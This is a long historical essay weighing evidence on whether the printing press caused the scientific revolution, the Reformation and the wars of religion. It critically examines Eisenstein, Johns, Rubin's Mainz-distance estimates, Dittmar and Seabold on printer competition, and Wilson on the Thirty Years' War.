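Johns found in the archives that authors and readers had good reason to distrust the book trade. He explains in *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books* that early printers were craftsmen who expected to use their own judgment about an author's wording. Authors who wanted to control the result had to go to the print shop and watch. Other printers reissued successful books without permission. By about 1525, pirates were producing Martin Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of his own printers. After Galileo published his telescope drawings of the Moon in 1610, rival publishers copied them quickly and badly. The bad copies were a serious problem for Galileo because the drawings were part of his evidence that the Moon had mountains.

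Johns's most pointed case is Tycho, whom Eisenstein had presented as a beneficiary of print. Tycho's first book, about a new star, came out in Copenhagen in 1573. He then moved to the island of Hven, where he built a castle-observatory and set up his own press, which was working by 1584. Paper shortages delayed his books, so he built a paper mill too, according to the University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe's Books*. On Hven, he produced a book on recent events in the heavens in 1588 and a volume of his letters in 1596. The Austin Chronicle's review of Johns, *The Nature of the Book*, describes Tycho delivering his observations by hand to educated noblemen and universities.

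Tycho therefore controlled the writing, the paper, the printing and much of the distribution. Johns concludes that Tycho's books were stable because of all this effort, which few authors could manage. In his view, printing preserves a text only when it is "put to use in particular ways", a phrase quoted by Williams (2004) in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*.

Both historians can be right about Tycho, because Eisenstein describes him as a reader and Johns as an author. The tables he checked at sixteen came from ordinary printers, and they were good enough for him to see that both theories were off and which was closer. When he had results to publish, he didn't want to depend on those printers. A reader can learn a lot by comparing books he doesn't fully trust, so Johns's case weakens Eisenstein's argument from fixity much more than her argument from comparison.

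### How the Royal Society made print believable

If the press did not make books trustworthy, something else had to. Much of Johns's evidence comes from seventeenth-century London, where the Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, kept a register of who had the right to print each title. London printers generally supported government licensing, which protected their businesses. When licensing ended in 1695, they pressed for a replacement, and Parliament later passed a copyright law.

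The Royal Society, founded in 1660 to promote experimental science, borrowed the idea of a register. According to the quotations from Johns's book in Whiki's *Johns 1998*, one or more fellows would "peruse" a new book, summarize or translate it, and report back at a later meeting. The Society could then record a discovery in its register with the discoverer's name and the date. Most fellows did not read the book themselves but trusted the gentlemen who had. Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, also published a journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*. People at the time constantly complained of "usurpation", meaning that someone had printed or claimed another person's work, and they could use the register to settle who had been first.

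These precautions did not always work. The chemist Robert Boyle kept careful records so that readers could follow his experiments as if they had been in the room, but people repeatedly stole his notes. In 1688, shortly after Joseph Streater finished printing Isaac Newton's *Principia*, the authorities arrested him in a crackdown on obscene books.

Johns shows convincingly that people had to work to make printed science credible. But the Royal Society's procedure also depended on the uniformity of printed copies that Eisenstein describes. When a fellow in London read and approved a book, his approval could help a reader in Paris or Danzig only if that reader's copy said nearly the same thing. Reviewing a manuscript would have told distant readers much less about the manuscripts they owned. The Society's rules, in turn, made the uniformity of printed copies more useful.

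Johns has had critics too. In a 2001 review, the literary scholar Cyndia Clegg faulted his book for naive scholarship and erroneous generalizations, according to Eudaemonist's *An Undisciplined Discipline?*. His evidence about pirates and patents in Restoration London also reveals little about how an astronomer in Nuremberg used his books in 1540.

### The exchange of 2002

In February 2002, the *American Historical Review* published a debate between the two historians. Eisenstein opened with *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*, Johns answered with *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*, and Eisenstein added a short reply. Williams quotes from both main articles.

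Eisenstein conceded that she and Johns agreed more than some reviewers had suggested, and she called his work "impressive in many respects". She also accepted that people had by then acknowledged the printing revolution. Her main complaint was that Johns jumped over hundreds of years and merged the arrival of print shops in the fifteenth century with the industrialization of printing four centuries later. Dating reliable print to the age of steam presses and copyright leaves out the changes of the 1470s and 1480s, which she feared historians would again overlook.

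Johns conceded that the beginning of print culture was one of the most important episodes in Western history, and said he wanted to supplement Eisenstein's book, not replace it. But he did not think more detail would be enough to repair it. Historians had learned a great deal since 1979 about how people read, and he argued that her approach could not easily absorb those findings. He called his own book "something of a draft manifesto" for another way of understanding why print was important.

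Neither Eisenstein nor Johns changed position on whether uniformity comes from the press or from the people around it. Some of this disagreement is about what "printing" means. In 1968, Eisenstein defined it as the establishment of presses in cities across Europe, along with new workshops, trade networks and occupations. Under this definition, a printers' guild is arguably part of printing, while for Johns it is one of the things that made printing reliable.

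Later research on surviving books has favored Johns on the narrower point. In a review of *Print, Manuscript and the Search for Order* by David McKitterick, a leading historian of early printed books, Johns (2006) wrote that McKitterick had shown in unmatched detail how printing introduced variation into texts. McKitterick treats standardization as something people achieved, with the press as only one factor. Johns also admitted that his side had no general history to rival Eisenstein's, and that many scholars would fall back on intuitive ideas about print until it did.

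The evidence supports a modest kind of fixity. Copies of an edition usually matched well enough for distant readers to discuss the same page, and a text with hundreds of copies was harder to lose. The evidence does not support the idea that people in 1550 or 1650 could trust a book because it was printed. The simpler story is still popular, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told it to AI audiences in June 2026.

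### Indulgences, tax forms and other small jobs

Peter Stallybrass, a literary scholar, thinks this debate pays too much attention to books. He points out that printers print sheets of paper, most of which never become books. When the British government first surveyed the country's industries in 1907, books made up only 14 percent of the value of printed goods.

Stallybrass's main example is the indulgence. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible in 1454 and 1455 to print 2,000 of them. Each was a form with blanks for a name and a date, which a clerk filled in by hand when someone bought it. Governments soon used printed forms too. Under Henry VIII, English officials ordered them to help collect a tax for a war against France, and one printed in London in 1515 still exists. Stallybrass concludes that the most radical effect of printing was to make people write by hand. Other historians had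 cited the survival of handwriting as evidence against a printing revolution, but he thinks the revolution produced much of that handwriting. He considers Eisenstein's main claim even stronger than she did.

These jobs used little paper for the number of copies printed. The printer who made 142,950 indulgences for the monastery of Montserrat would have needed about 36,000 sheets if he fitted four on each, as a printer in Augsburg did with certificates of confession. An edition of 180 Gutenberg Bibles took about 58,000 sheets and went to at most 180 buyers. The indulgences could reach more than a hundred thousand people, many of whom would never own a book.

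Eisenstein herself had urged historians to give indulgences and calendars at least as much attention as the famous Bibles. Stallybrass gives good reason to think that printing changed how churches and governments raised money within a few decades. His evidence gives less support to the claim that printing made science possible. An indulgence didn't have to be accurate about the world, and buyers trusted it because of the Church's seal, not because every copy had the same wording.

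### Counting famous people

Historians argue mostly from cases, but Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2017), in *How the medium shapes the message*, tried to measure the effect of printing with two collections of biographies. One contains people with articles in more than fifteen language editions of Wikipedia, and the other contains over three thousand artists and scientists from printed encyclopedias. For each twenty-year period, they counted the births of people who later became famous and divided by the number of years and the world's population.

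The rate was roughly flat for about 1,500 years. A statistical test for sudden changes found only one between 500 and 1650, at about the time Gutenberg began printing, when the rate rose by more than half. The jump disappeared when the data included only the kinds of people who were already prominent before printing, such as political and religious leaders. The increase came mainly from artists and scientists.

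A jump in the fifteenth century could have many causes, because the Italian Renaissance was under way and trade was growing, so the researchers also compared 5,335 cities. A rich city might attract printers and also produce scientists for other reasons, which would make a simple comparison misleading. They therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Printers spread outward from Mainz, so nearby places tended to get presses earlier. If distance from Mainz affects the number of famous scientists only through the press, then the resulting difference between near and far cities is due to printing.

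| People born in the city | Estimated effect of a press by 1500 (log units) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 0.222 | 0.043 |
| Artists | 0.302 | 0.067 |
| Political leaders | 0.130 | 0.081 |

The effects on scientists and artists are statistically significant, but the effect on political leaders is not. Jara-Figueroa and colleagues take this as a sign that printing helped create a new cultural elite. But the 95 percent confidence interval for political leaders runs from about −0.03 to 0.29, which includes the estimate for scientists, so the data don't clearly show that printing did more for scientists than for political leaders. The paper also gives two starting dates for the births it counts, 1450 in the text and 1400 beside the table. If the earlier date is right, some of these people grew up before any city had a press.

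In a second test, limited to cities that had printers, each year's delay in getting a press was associated with a delay of about thirteen years in the birth of the city's first famous scientist, with a 95 percent range of about two to twenty-four years. It seems unlikely that getting a press one year later caused so long a delay. With only 73 cities, a few early or late births could change the estimate substantially.

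The conclusion also depends on the assumption about Mainz. The city lies on the Rhine, near many of the trading towns of southern Germany and the Low Countries, so cities close to it may have had more merchants, craftsmen and schools even without a press. The comparison of 5,335 cities doesn't adjust for any of these advantages or for population.

A larger difficulty is that printing affects who becomes famous as well as what people achieve. Eisenstein wrote in 1968 that medieval stone-carvers had styles as distinctive as those of Renaissance artists, but that we know little about them because records of their lives disappeared. The number of biographies would jump if printers preserved more names, even if nobody became more talented. The researchers accept much of this. They present their results as evidence that new media change the historical record, and warn that their data reflect the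 choices of Wikipedia editors and encyclopedia writers. Their study supports Eisenstein on preservation more directly than on science. It can't settle her dispute with Johns, because the same pattern would appear if printing had its effects through guilds and learned societies.

### Could science have managed with scribes?

Scribes had copied planetary tables for centuries, and a nobleman as rich as Tycho could probably have bought two sets in manuscript, but a student of ordinary means would have found it much harder. The best-supported effect of printing on science is therefore that it made more copies available. Clark, in *The End of Print*, writes that the first European presses were new only in the pace and scale of their output, since the new books looked just like the old ones. With more copies, more people could compare theories, notice errors and build on one another's results. Printing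 thus helped produce modern science, but was not enough to do so alone.

Nobody has shown how much longer science would have taken without printing. By the time Newton published the *Principia*, astronomers also had telescopes, better mathematics and learned societies. Eisenstein herself called printing "an agent, not the agent" of change. Cowen's statement that the press made the scientific revolution possible goes further, because it implies that Europeans could not have had one with scribes alone.

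## Did printing cause the Reformation?

Of the effects people attribute to printing, the Reformation has the best evidence. Researchers can compare hundreds of cities, with and without presses, that chose between the same two churches within a few decades, whereas they can't observe sixteenth-century astronomy without printed tables. If even this evidence leaves the size of the effect in doubt, forecasters should expect less certainty about printing's effect on the Enlightenment or the French Revolution.

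Luther called printing "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace". Febvre and Martin, the French historians who doubted that print helped Copernicus, called it "ridiculous" to treat the Reformation as the child of the press. The economist Jared Rubin quotes both remarks in a working paper, *Printing and Protestants* (2012), and then tries to measure printing's effect on the Reformation.

### Luther had presses and Hus did not

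Luther circulated his theses against indulgences in October 1517, and within months printers in several cities, including Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel, had issued them. By 1520 he had written 30 works that together sold more than 300,000 copies. Most of the controversy took place in pamphlets of about eight pages. Paper was heavy to transport and there was no copyright, so a pamphlet usually spread when a printer in the next city got a copy and reprinted it. According to Mark Edwards's *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther* (1994), German-speaking printers issued about 10,000 pamphlet editions between 1500 and 1530, almost three-quarters of them between 1520 and 1526. Luther alone wrote about a fifth of the total.

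These figures show how heavily Luther's side used the press, but the movement also created work for printers. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) found a sharp rise in religious printing in German immediately after 1517, in both Catholic and Protestant cities, and a similar rise in non-religious books. Printers had often been left with unsold Latin books, and Luther gave them something that many more people wanted to buy.

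A better argument for the press compares Luther with reformers who lived before it was invented. *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016), a survey of social science research, describes two of them. John Wyclif, an English theologian who died in 1384, attacked the greed of the clergy and wanted Christians to return to the Bible. Jan Hus, a preacher in Prague, condemned the sale of indulgences a century before Luther did, and the Church burned him at the stake in 1415. The authorities suppressed Wyclif's followers, the Lollards, and Hus's ideas never took hold in much of Europe beyond Bohemia. Becker, Pfaff and Rubin conclude that people had wanted reform for at least two centuries before 1517. Something other than new demand for reform must therefore explain Luther's success, and the press is an obvious candidate.

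Printing isn't the only possible explanation for Luther's success. He lived in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose federation of principalities and cities in which the emperor had little power outside his own lands. Luther's prince, Frederick the Wise of Saxony, seems to have remained a pious Catholic with an enormous collection of relics, but he refused to send Luther to Rome. The Ottoman armies advancing through Hungary also distracted the emperor and the pope. Comparing two or three reformers can't separate the effect of the press from the effects of Frederick's protection and the emperor's distraction.

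The earlier cases also don't fit the argument neatly. Hus's followers defeated several crusades, reached a settlement with the Church in 1436, and were still the majority in Bohemia when Luther wrote his theses. Reformers could evidently hold a kingdom without printing. Printing was also not enough to protect the Florentine friar Girolamo Savonarola. In the 1490s, printers issued dozens of his sermons and tracts attacking corruption in the Church, but the authorities hanged and burned him in 1498.

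### How a pamphlet reached people who couldn't read

Perhaps one German in twenty could read, though the share was much higher in towns. The historian Robert Scribner argued that most people therefore learned about the Reformation from sermons, songs, conversation and pictures. In *For the Sake of Simple Folk*, he studied the woodcuts that mocked the pope and the clergy for viewers who couldn't follow a theological argument. He also doubted that the early Reformation had mass support, and thought historians should explain the behavior of its leaders and militants.

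Pamphlets didn't have to persuade each convert directly, which weakens the objection that few people could read. Peddlers called out the titles of printed sheets to attract buyers, and literate people read aloud to others. Clergymen and educated townspeople read the pamphlets, then preached or argued for what they had read. The woodcuts were also printed, so their influence is partly evidence for the importance of printing.

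Events in Zurich in 1522 show how hard it is to separate the effects of print from those of preaching. A printer and his workers broke the Lenten fast by eating meat, with the pastor Huldrych Zwingli present. The city arrested them, and Zwingli preached a sermon in their defense. The sermon then came out as a pamphlet, which opened a public debate.

Andrew Pettegree, a historian of the book, makes a broader version of Scribner's argument in *Reformation and the Culture of Persuasion*. He thinks people changed their religion through preaching, singing, drama and print together, usually alongside their neighbors. He suggests that the sheer number of pamphlets made the movement look unstoppable, even to people who never read them. In *Reformation and the Book*, Pettegree and Hall accept that print was crucial in Germany in Luther's first years but question whether the rest of Europe followed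 the German pattern.

### Comparing cities by their distance from Mainz

After adjusting for city size, the presence of bishops and universities, and other differences, Rubin found that having a press by 1500 made a city 11 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. For 1530, when pamphlets should have mattered most, the difference was almost exactly zero. Before these adjustments, cities with an early press were less likely to be Protestant. Among the 756 cities in his data, 30 percent of those with an early press were Protestant in 1600, compared with 35 percent of the others. But printers went to big cities, and to cities with bishops and universities, where the Catholic clergy were strong.

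The adjustment can only include what somebody recorded. For example, nobody knows each city's literacy rate before printing, which could have affected both whether a printer settled there and how the city responded to Luther. To get around this, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, as Jara-Figueroa and colleagues later did for famous scientists. Nearby cities got presses earlier partly because of trade secrecy, which had nothing to do with religion. VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change* explains that the metal alloys and the method of casting type were secret, and the first known manual on making type appeared only in 1540.

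A made-up example shows how the method works. Suppose that among cities near Mainz, 60 percent have a press and 50 percent turn Protestant, while among cities far away both figures are 40 percent. Being near Mainz adds 20 percentage points to a city's chance of having a press and 10 points to its chance of turning Protestant. If the press is the only reason distance from Mainz matters, the 20 points of extra printing produced the 10 points of extra Protestantism, so a press raises a city's chance of turning Protestant by 10 divided by 20, or 50 points.

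Rubin's real calculation also adjusts for city size, bishops, universities, trade, region and the distance to Wittenberg and Zurich, where Luther and Zwingli worked. His results, in percentage points, are:

| Protestant by | Effect of a press, ordinary adjustment | Effect of a press, using distance from Mainz | 95 percent range for the Mainz estimate | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 0.1 | 52.1 | 33 to 71 | 200 |
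| 1560 | 9.4 | 43.6 | 19 to 68 | 361 |
| 1600 | 11.0 | 28.7 | 1 to 56 | 316 |

The published article, Rubin (2014), gives an effect of at least 29 percentage points by 1600. Rubin thinks the effect shrank because more cities got presses and because princes and the Catholic revival came to matter more.

He leaves out countries where every city ended up on the same side. Venice, the capital of the printing trade, stayed Catholic with the rest of Italy, and the cities of Scandinavia all became Lutheran. His estimates are therefore mostly about the Holy Roman Empire, where cities and princes could choose either side, and don't apply to places where a king or the Inquisition decided.

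### How the Mainz method could go wrong

Rubin's explanation for the jump from zero to 52 points for 1530 is that the Church was one of the largest early customers for printing, so presses tended to go where the clergy were strongest and reform was hardest. An ordinary comparison would then hide the effect of the press. This is plausible, but the jump could also have arisen because distance from Mainz affected religion in some other way.

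The method magnifies even a small effect of that kind. In the made-up example, if cities near Mainz were 2 points more Protestant for some reason unrelated to printing, dividing by 20 percent would turn those 2 points into an error of 10. In Rubin's data, halving the distance to Mainz raised the chance of a press by only about 12 points, so each point of unrelated difference would shift the estimate by about 8. On this rough calculation, the whole effect for 1530 would disappear if, for reasons he hadn't adjusted for, cities were 6 or 7 points more Protestant with each halving of the distance.

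Distance from Mainz could have affected the spread of the Reformation in ways other than through printing. Merchants from the trading cities near Mainz carried news as well as goods. The indulgence that provoked Luther also raised money for the archbishop of Mainz, so people closer to the city may have had more reason to resent it. Rubin found that, after his adjustments, distance from Mainz didn't predict other characteristics of a city, such as whether it had a bishop, governed itself or grew quickly in the fifteenth century. This is reassuring, but nobody can run the same check on resentment of the indulgence.

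The result for 1600 is the weakest. Its range nearly reaches zero, and when Rubin tried a different statistical method with the same instrument, the estimate for that year became negative, though not statistically significant. Distance from Wittenberg, Luther's town, mattered more by then. A city twice as far away as another was about 24 percentage points less likely to be Protestant in 1600, compared with about 9 points in 1530.

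The connection was also loose in individual cities. Augsburg produced more religious pamphlets between 1517 and 1530 than any other city in Rubin's data, but he classes it as Catholic in 1530. Cologne was among the largest printing centers in Germany but never became Protestant. Of the German-speaking cities that printed religious pamphlets in those years, 43 percent were Protestant by 1530, compared with 30 percent of those that didn't. That gap could easily be due to chance.

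### When a printer died

The economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold argue that competition among printers, not just having a press, determined what a city printed. City councils in Germany opposed Luther at first, and they paid printers for official work. A city's only printer could lose this income by publishing Luther. In a city with several printers, usually just one had the council's work, and the others needed something else to sell. In Basel, where printers had mostly produced Latin books for scholars, Adam Petri cornered the local market in Protestant works. Many printers would work for either side. Johan Knappe of Erfurt, for example, published both Luther and the papal condemnation of him.

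Dittmar and Seabold studied about 190 German-speaking cities. Only 55 had printing before 1517, and half of those had no more than two firms, according to their column *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, reposted on Naked Capitalism in 2015. One additional firm just before the Reformation was associated with about 20 percent more Protestant content afterwards. Competition also lowered book prices, which fell by a quarter when a new firm entered a city, according to the researchers' summary on a London School of Economics blog.

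Lively, open-minded cities might attract more printers and also like Luther more, so Dittmar and Seabold (2019) looked for changes in competition unrelated to a city's character. They used the deaths of printers in the ten years before the Reformation. Printers in the same city often agreed not to compete, and a death could break up such an agreement and let newcomers in. After adjusting for how many printers a city already had, the timing of a death is largely luck. *New media and competition* reports that this method confirms the paper's other results, that competition increased Protestant printing and that Protestant printing led cities to change their laws.

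*New Media and Market Structure* (2017), a preliminary draft, uses printers' deaths as the instrument and estimates that each additional firm led to about 134 more Protestant publications between 1518 and 1554, but also to about 56 more Catholic ones. An earlier version, *Media, markets and institutional change* (2015), had emphasized that competition mattered more for Protestant ideas. According to the 2017 draft, the data can't consistently rule out an equal effect on both sides. The count of firms may also exaggerate competition, because it covers a whole decade and could include both a dead printer and the man who replaced him.

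The researchers sorted authors into Protestants and Catholics by the wording of their titles, and got 86 percent of the known authors right. The mistakes are easy to understand, because Protestants also claimed to be the true, old, catholic church. For example, the draft illustrates a Catholic title with a defense of the "catholike olde belefe" by John Old, an English Protestant in exile.

The last step, from pamphlets to laws, is the least certain. Dittmar and Seabold counted a city as reformed if it passed a law reorganizing its church, which often also set up schools and poor relief. In most versions of their estimate, multiplying Protestant publications by about 2.7 made such a law 22 to 34 percentage points more likely. But a prince or a regional dispute could affect a whole group of cities at once, so it matters how cities compare with their neighbors. When Dittmar and Seabold compared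 only cities in the same region, the estimate fell to 17 points, with a 95 percent range from about −5 to 39. Too few printers died in neighboring cities to give a more precise estimate.

### Students who came home from Wittenberg

The sociologists Kim and Pfaff (2012), in *Structure and Dynamics of Religious Insurgency*, proposed that university students carried the Reformation from city to city. They examined 457 cities in the Empire between 1523 and 1545 and counted the students each had sent to Wittenberg and Basel, which were centers of reform, and to Cologne and Louvain, which defended the old Church. Cities that sent more students to Wittenberg and Basel were more likely to adopt the Reformation, and those that sent more to Cologne and Louvain were less likely to.

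Unlike a pamphlet, a returning student could preach, answer objections, and persuade relatives on the city council. Joining a heresy was dangerous, and people may have been more willing to risk it with someone they knew. According to a VoxEU column, historians have also long emphasized Luther's personal connections, including his travels, his constant letter-writing, and the students who went home after hearing him lecture.

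The students' role doesn't rule out printing as a cause, because students bought pamphlets too, and Luther's printed works helped attract them to Wittenberg. But Rubin adjusted his estimates only for whether a city had a university and how far it was from Wittenberg, not for how many of its young men had studied there. If cities near Mainz sent more students to reforming universities for reasons unrelated to printing, he has attributed some of the students' influence to the press. Nobody has yet shown how much of the Reformation's spread came through printing and how much through students.

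### One Reformation, no second Europe

Even if Rubin's estimates are exactly right, they don't show what would have happened without printing, because they compare cities within a Europe that already had presses and was going through the Reformation.

Imagine 100 cities, half of them with a press. Of the 50 with a press, 35 turn Protestant, or 70 percent. Of the 50 without, 20 do, or 40 percent. The press seems to add 30 points. How many of the 100 would have turned Protestant if nobody had invented printing? That depends on how the 30 points came about:

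| What the presses did | Protestant cities with printing | Protestant cities without printing |
|---|---|---|
| Each press influenced only its own city | 55 | 40 |
| The movement needed print to get started anywhere | 55 | 0 |
| Presses attracted preachers who would otherwise have converted other cities | 55 | 55 |

A researcher would measure the same 30 points in all three cases. Comparing cities leaves out the effect of anything they shared, including the fact that Luther's works were already in print. People in a city without a press could still hear a preacher who had read a pamphlet from Nuremberg. If that city converted, its conversion would count as evidence against the press, even if it would never have happened without printing elsewhere.

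Rubin himself says there is no counterfactual history to show whether the Reformation would have succeeded without printing. His survey with Becker and Pfaff doesn't treat the press as enough on its own. *Diffusion of Protestantism in Northern Europe* quotes the survey's list of established causes: the press, the Ottoman threat, the divided Empire, and networks of sympathetic students and intellectuals. Printing was very probably a contributing cause, and the city studies give good reason to think it affected where Protestantism took hold first. Estimates of how much smaller the movement would have been without it are still mostly guesswork. The closest thing to a test is Bohemia, where Hus's followers started without a press and kept their own church for about two hundred years after his death, though few of their neighbors joined them.

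## Did printing cause the wars of religion and the witch trials?

Cowen and Jedlička suggest that if printing helped to split the western Church, it may also be partly to blame for the wars between the two sides. Their argument is that printing made a lasting split more likely and that the split made war more likely. The studies of Reformation cities are relevant only to the first claim. The second needs its own evidence, and even if both claims are true, printing's effect on war is smaller than its effect on the Church.

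### Combining the two links

Suppose Europe had a 30 percent chance of a lasting schism without printing and an 80 percent chance with it. Suppose also that a schism raised the chance of a major war from 50 to 90 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but these illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Without printing | With printing |
|---|---|---|
| Schism, then war | 30% × 90% = 27% | 80% × 90% = 72% |
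| No schism, but war anyway | 70% × 50% = 35% | 20% × 50% = 10% |
| Total chance of war | 62% | 82% |

Printing raises the chance of schism by 50 percentage points but the chance of a major war by only 20, from 62 to 82 percent, because a major war was fairly likely without it. Of those 82 points, 72 come from wars that follow a schism, so most of the wars would look religious. People looking back would therefore probably blame the press for more than the 20 points it added, which are about a quarter of the total.

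The result also depends on which wars we count. If we count only wars between Catholics and Protestants, which require a schism, the second row drops out and printing raises the chance of war from 27 to 72 percent. If we count every war, the chance is close to 100 percent with or without a press. Using a catalog of conflicts that killed at least 32 people, the economist Murat Iyigun counts about 215 among Europeans between 1450 and 1600, or roughly three every two years (*Ottoman Conquests and European Ecclesiastical Pluralism*, 2006).

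Europeans had also fought over religion long before they had presses. In the early thirteenth century, the Church launched the Albigensian Crusade to destroy the Cathars, a rival Christian movement (Leeson and Russ 2017, *Witch Trials*). The followers of Jan Hus fought the Hussite Wars from 1419 to 1434, which ended about twenty years before Gutenberg finished his Bible. So religious war didn't require printing, though printing could still have made it more likely.

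### Sixty-three years of peace in Germany

The historian Peter Wilson writes in *The 30 Years' War (1618-48) and the Second Defenestration of Prague* (2018) that the Thirty Years' War killed at least five million people in the Holy Roman Empire, about a fifth of its population. He rejects the common view that the war was the climax of a century of religious hatred that began with Luther, and one of his best reasons is the long peace before it. In 1555, the Peace of Augsburg gave Lutherans legal recognition and let each prince choose between the two churches. The Empire then had 63 years of relative peace, the longest such period in modern German history until the peace since 1945 overtook it in 2008. Spanish and Dutch troops joined a war over Cologne in the 1580s, but neither country let it grow into a larger one.

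In sixteenth-century France, by contrast, the kings, like most European rulers, chose one church for the whole country, which turned everyone in the other church into a potential rebel. Civil wars began there in 1562. Both countries had printers and large numbers of Protestants, so the contrast suggests that the link from schism to war has a scope condition, a circumstance it depends on. War was more likely where neither church could be safe while the other controlled the government. The two countries differed in many other ways, so this comparison isn't proof.

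Wilson traces the war of 1618 to the Empire's constitution, under which the emperor shared power with the princes. Several princes wanted a larger share. They also quarreled over the lands that bishops and abbots ruled, which made up about a seventh of the Empire. The peace of 1555 had reserved these lands for Catholics, but in deliberately ambiguous terms. Noble families had long used the lands to provide for younger sons and unmarried daughters, and the Protestant families didn't want to give that up. Meanwhile, the Habsburgs, the family that supplied the emperors, needed taxes to defend Hungary against the Ottomans. Many of the nobles who controlled those taxes were Protestant, and they demanded religious and political concessions in return.

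By 1617, the Habsburg heir, Archduke Ferdinand, was trying to restore his family's power and giving new court and military posts only to Catholics. The next year, alarmed Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Habsburg councillors and their secretary out of a castle window. All three survived. Neither side wanted a long war, but Spain, the Dutch, Denmark, Sweden and France joined in or paid others to fight, mostly to weaken a rival or to stop one from winning.

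The armies didn't divide neatly by religion. Most Lutheran princes stayed neutral or supported the Catholic emperor, Catholic France backed the Protestant Danes and Swedes, and a Calvinist commanded the emperor's army in 1647 and 1648. Wilson adds on Rorotoko, a website where authors introduce their books, that every party appealed for help but few did so on religious grounds. In an earlier article, *The causes of the Thirty Years War 1618-48* (Wilson, 2008), he concluded that the war was neither inevitable nor the result of irreconcilable religious antagonism.

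This is good evidence that most of the people in charge weren't fighting about doctrine, but a political war can still have a religious schism among its contributing causes. Ferdinand could use Catholicism as a test of loyalty only because there was another church to belong to, and without Protestant princes there would have been no quarrel over whether Protestants could hold the Church's lands. Wilson himself says that religious differences sharpened the political ones.

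The evidence is stronger against the idea that the schism made a war of this size likely. In *The Thirty Years War* (Lind, Haude and colleagues, 2018), a discussion among five historians, Gunner Lind says that in 1600 or 1610 it would have been safe to predict another big war fairly soon. But he doubts that such a long and destructive war was likely, even several years after it had begun. Between 1621 and 1630, the Protestant side kept collapsing and somebody had to rebuild it. Armies had also learned to live by taking what they needed from the population, so a ruler who ran out of money could keep fighting. Anyone who blames printing for the five million deaths therefore has to add at least one more causal step, from a war to a thirty-year war, which further reduces printing's share of the responsibility.

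The theologian William Cavanaugh objects to the label "wars of religion". In *The Myth of Religious Violence* (2009), he argues that people in the sixteenth century didn't separate religion from politics as we do, and that later writers used the story of religious wars to justify the secular state. Wilson agrees that more secular ages projected the idea onto the past. This is a fair warning against guessing at motives, but if nobody at the time could separate the two, calling the wars political is no more accurate. The objection also doesn't refute the two-link argument, which depends on whether a Europe with one church would have had fewer wars, whatever we call them.

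### How the Ottomans helped Protestants and delayed the fighting

The Habsburgs needed money to defend Hungary because Ottoman armies were advancing into Europe just as Lutheranism was spreading. The Ottomans defeated Hungary in 1526 and besieged Vienna in 1529. Many historians have suggested that the emperor couldn't crush Protestant princes while he needed their help against the sultan. Iyigun tested this in *Luther and Suleyman* (2008), using records of violent conflicts from 1401 to 1700. Catholics and Protestants fought each other less when the Ottomans were fighting in Europe. Around the beginning of the sixteenth century, Ottoman conquests reduced the number of new conflicts among Europeans by about 25 percent.

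The sultans chose when to attack, which could distort this result. Iyigun answers that a sensible sultan would have attacked while Europeans were busy fighting each other. Ottoman campaigns would then have coincided with more European wars, not fewer, so the true effect may be larger than his estimate. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that sultans were well informed about their enemies and free to choose when to attack.

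The Ottoman threat probably made the schism more likely to last, by giving Protestants time to establish themselves, and for a while made war between the churches less likely. Leeson and Russ, citing Iyigun, suggest that the weakening of this threat in the later sixteenth century helped bring back the religious wars.

### A Bible on the end of a halberd

Crowds rather than armies did much of the killing in France. The historian Natalie Zemon Davis studied Catholic and Protestant accounts of these riots, mostly from the 1560s and early 1570s, in *The Rites of Violence* (Davis, 1973). Each side had reason to exaggerate the other's cruelty, so she gave special weight to what writers reported about their own side. Other historians had explained the riots by grain prices or envy of rich Protestants. Davis accepted that some religious riots had such causes, but thought many were about religion.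 The rioters wanted to prove that their enemies' beliefs were false and to rid the town of what they called pollution.

A weaver in Tournai, for example, seized the consecrated wafer from a priest during Mass and crumbled it to show the congregation that it wasn't God. Catholics killing Protestants in Orléans in 1572 asked their victims why God didn't save them. In these cases, at least, the link from schism to violence is direct, because Protestant or Catholic beliefs were the reason for each attack.

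The historian Mack Holt, discussed in Theopolis Institute's *Wars of Decontamination* (2010), also considers the French wars religious, but he doubts that three generations were willing to die over what happened to the bread at Mass. By religion he means "a body of believers" rather than a body of beliefs. On his account, each side saw the other as a threat to the community. Historians have not settled how far the schism changed community life in France, according to Barbara Diefendorf's *Reflections on Community and Identity*.

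Preachers encouraged the violence in sermons, which did not require a printing press. In 1562, a Calvinist pastor read his congregation the passage in Deuteronomy that commands the Israelites to smash other peoples' altars. In 1568, Catholic preachers in Paris described how dogs ate the body of Jezebel, a wicked queen in the Bible. Crowds had also attacked Jews in Barcelona and Valencia in 1391, about sixty years before Gutenberg began printing.

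Printed books appear in Davis's evidence mainly as targets. In Angers, a Catholic crowd took a gilded French Bible from a rich merchant's house, paraded it through the streets on the end of a halberd (a long-handled axe), and threw it in the river, shouting that they had drowned the truth of all the devils. In Normandy and Provence, killers stuffed pages of Protestant Bibles into the mouths and wounds of the dead. Printing had made the French Bible common enough for Catholics to see it as a sign of the enemy. But relics and holy wafers, which were not printed, provoked Protestant crowds in much the same way.

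Pamphlets may have done more to keep the hatred going. In *Hatred in Print* (2002), the historian Luc Racaut argues that French Catholics used the press far more effectively than earlier historians had recognized. Their pamphlets accused Protestants of secret orgies and of plotting rebellion, and compared them to the Cathars, whom a crusade had destroyed in the thirteenth century. Printing could then have made war more likely even after the churches had split, apart from any role it had in causing the split. In the invented example, if such pamphlets raised the chance of war after a schism from 90 to 95 percent, printing would add 24 points to the chance of war instead of 20. The same pamphlets also helped keep France mostly Catholic, so printing didn't only help Protestantism.

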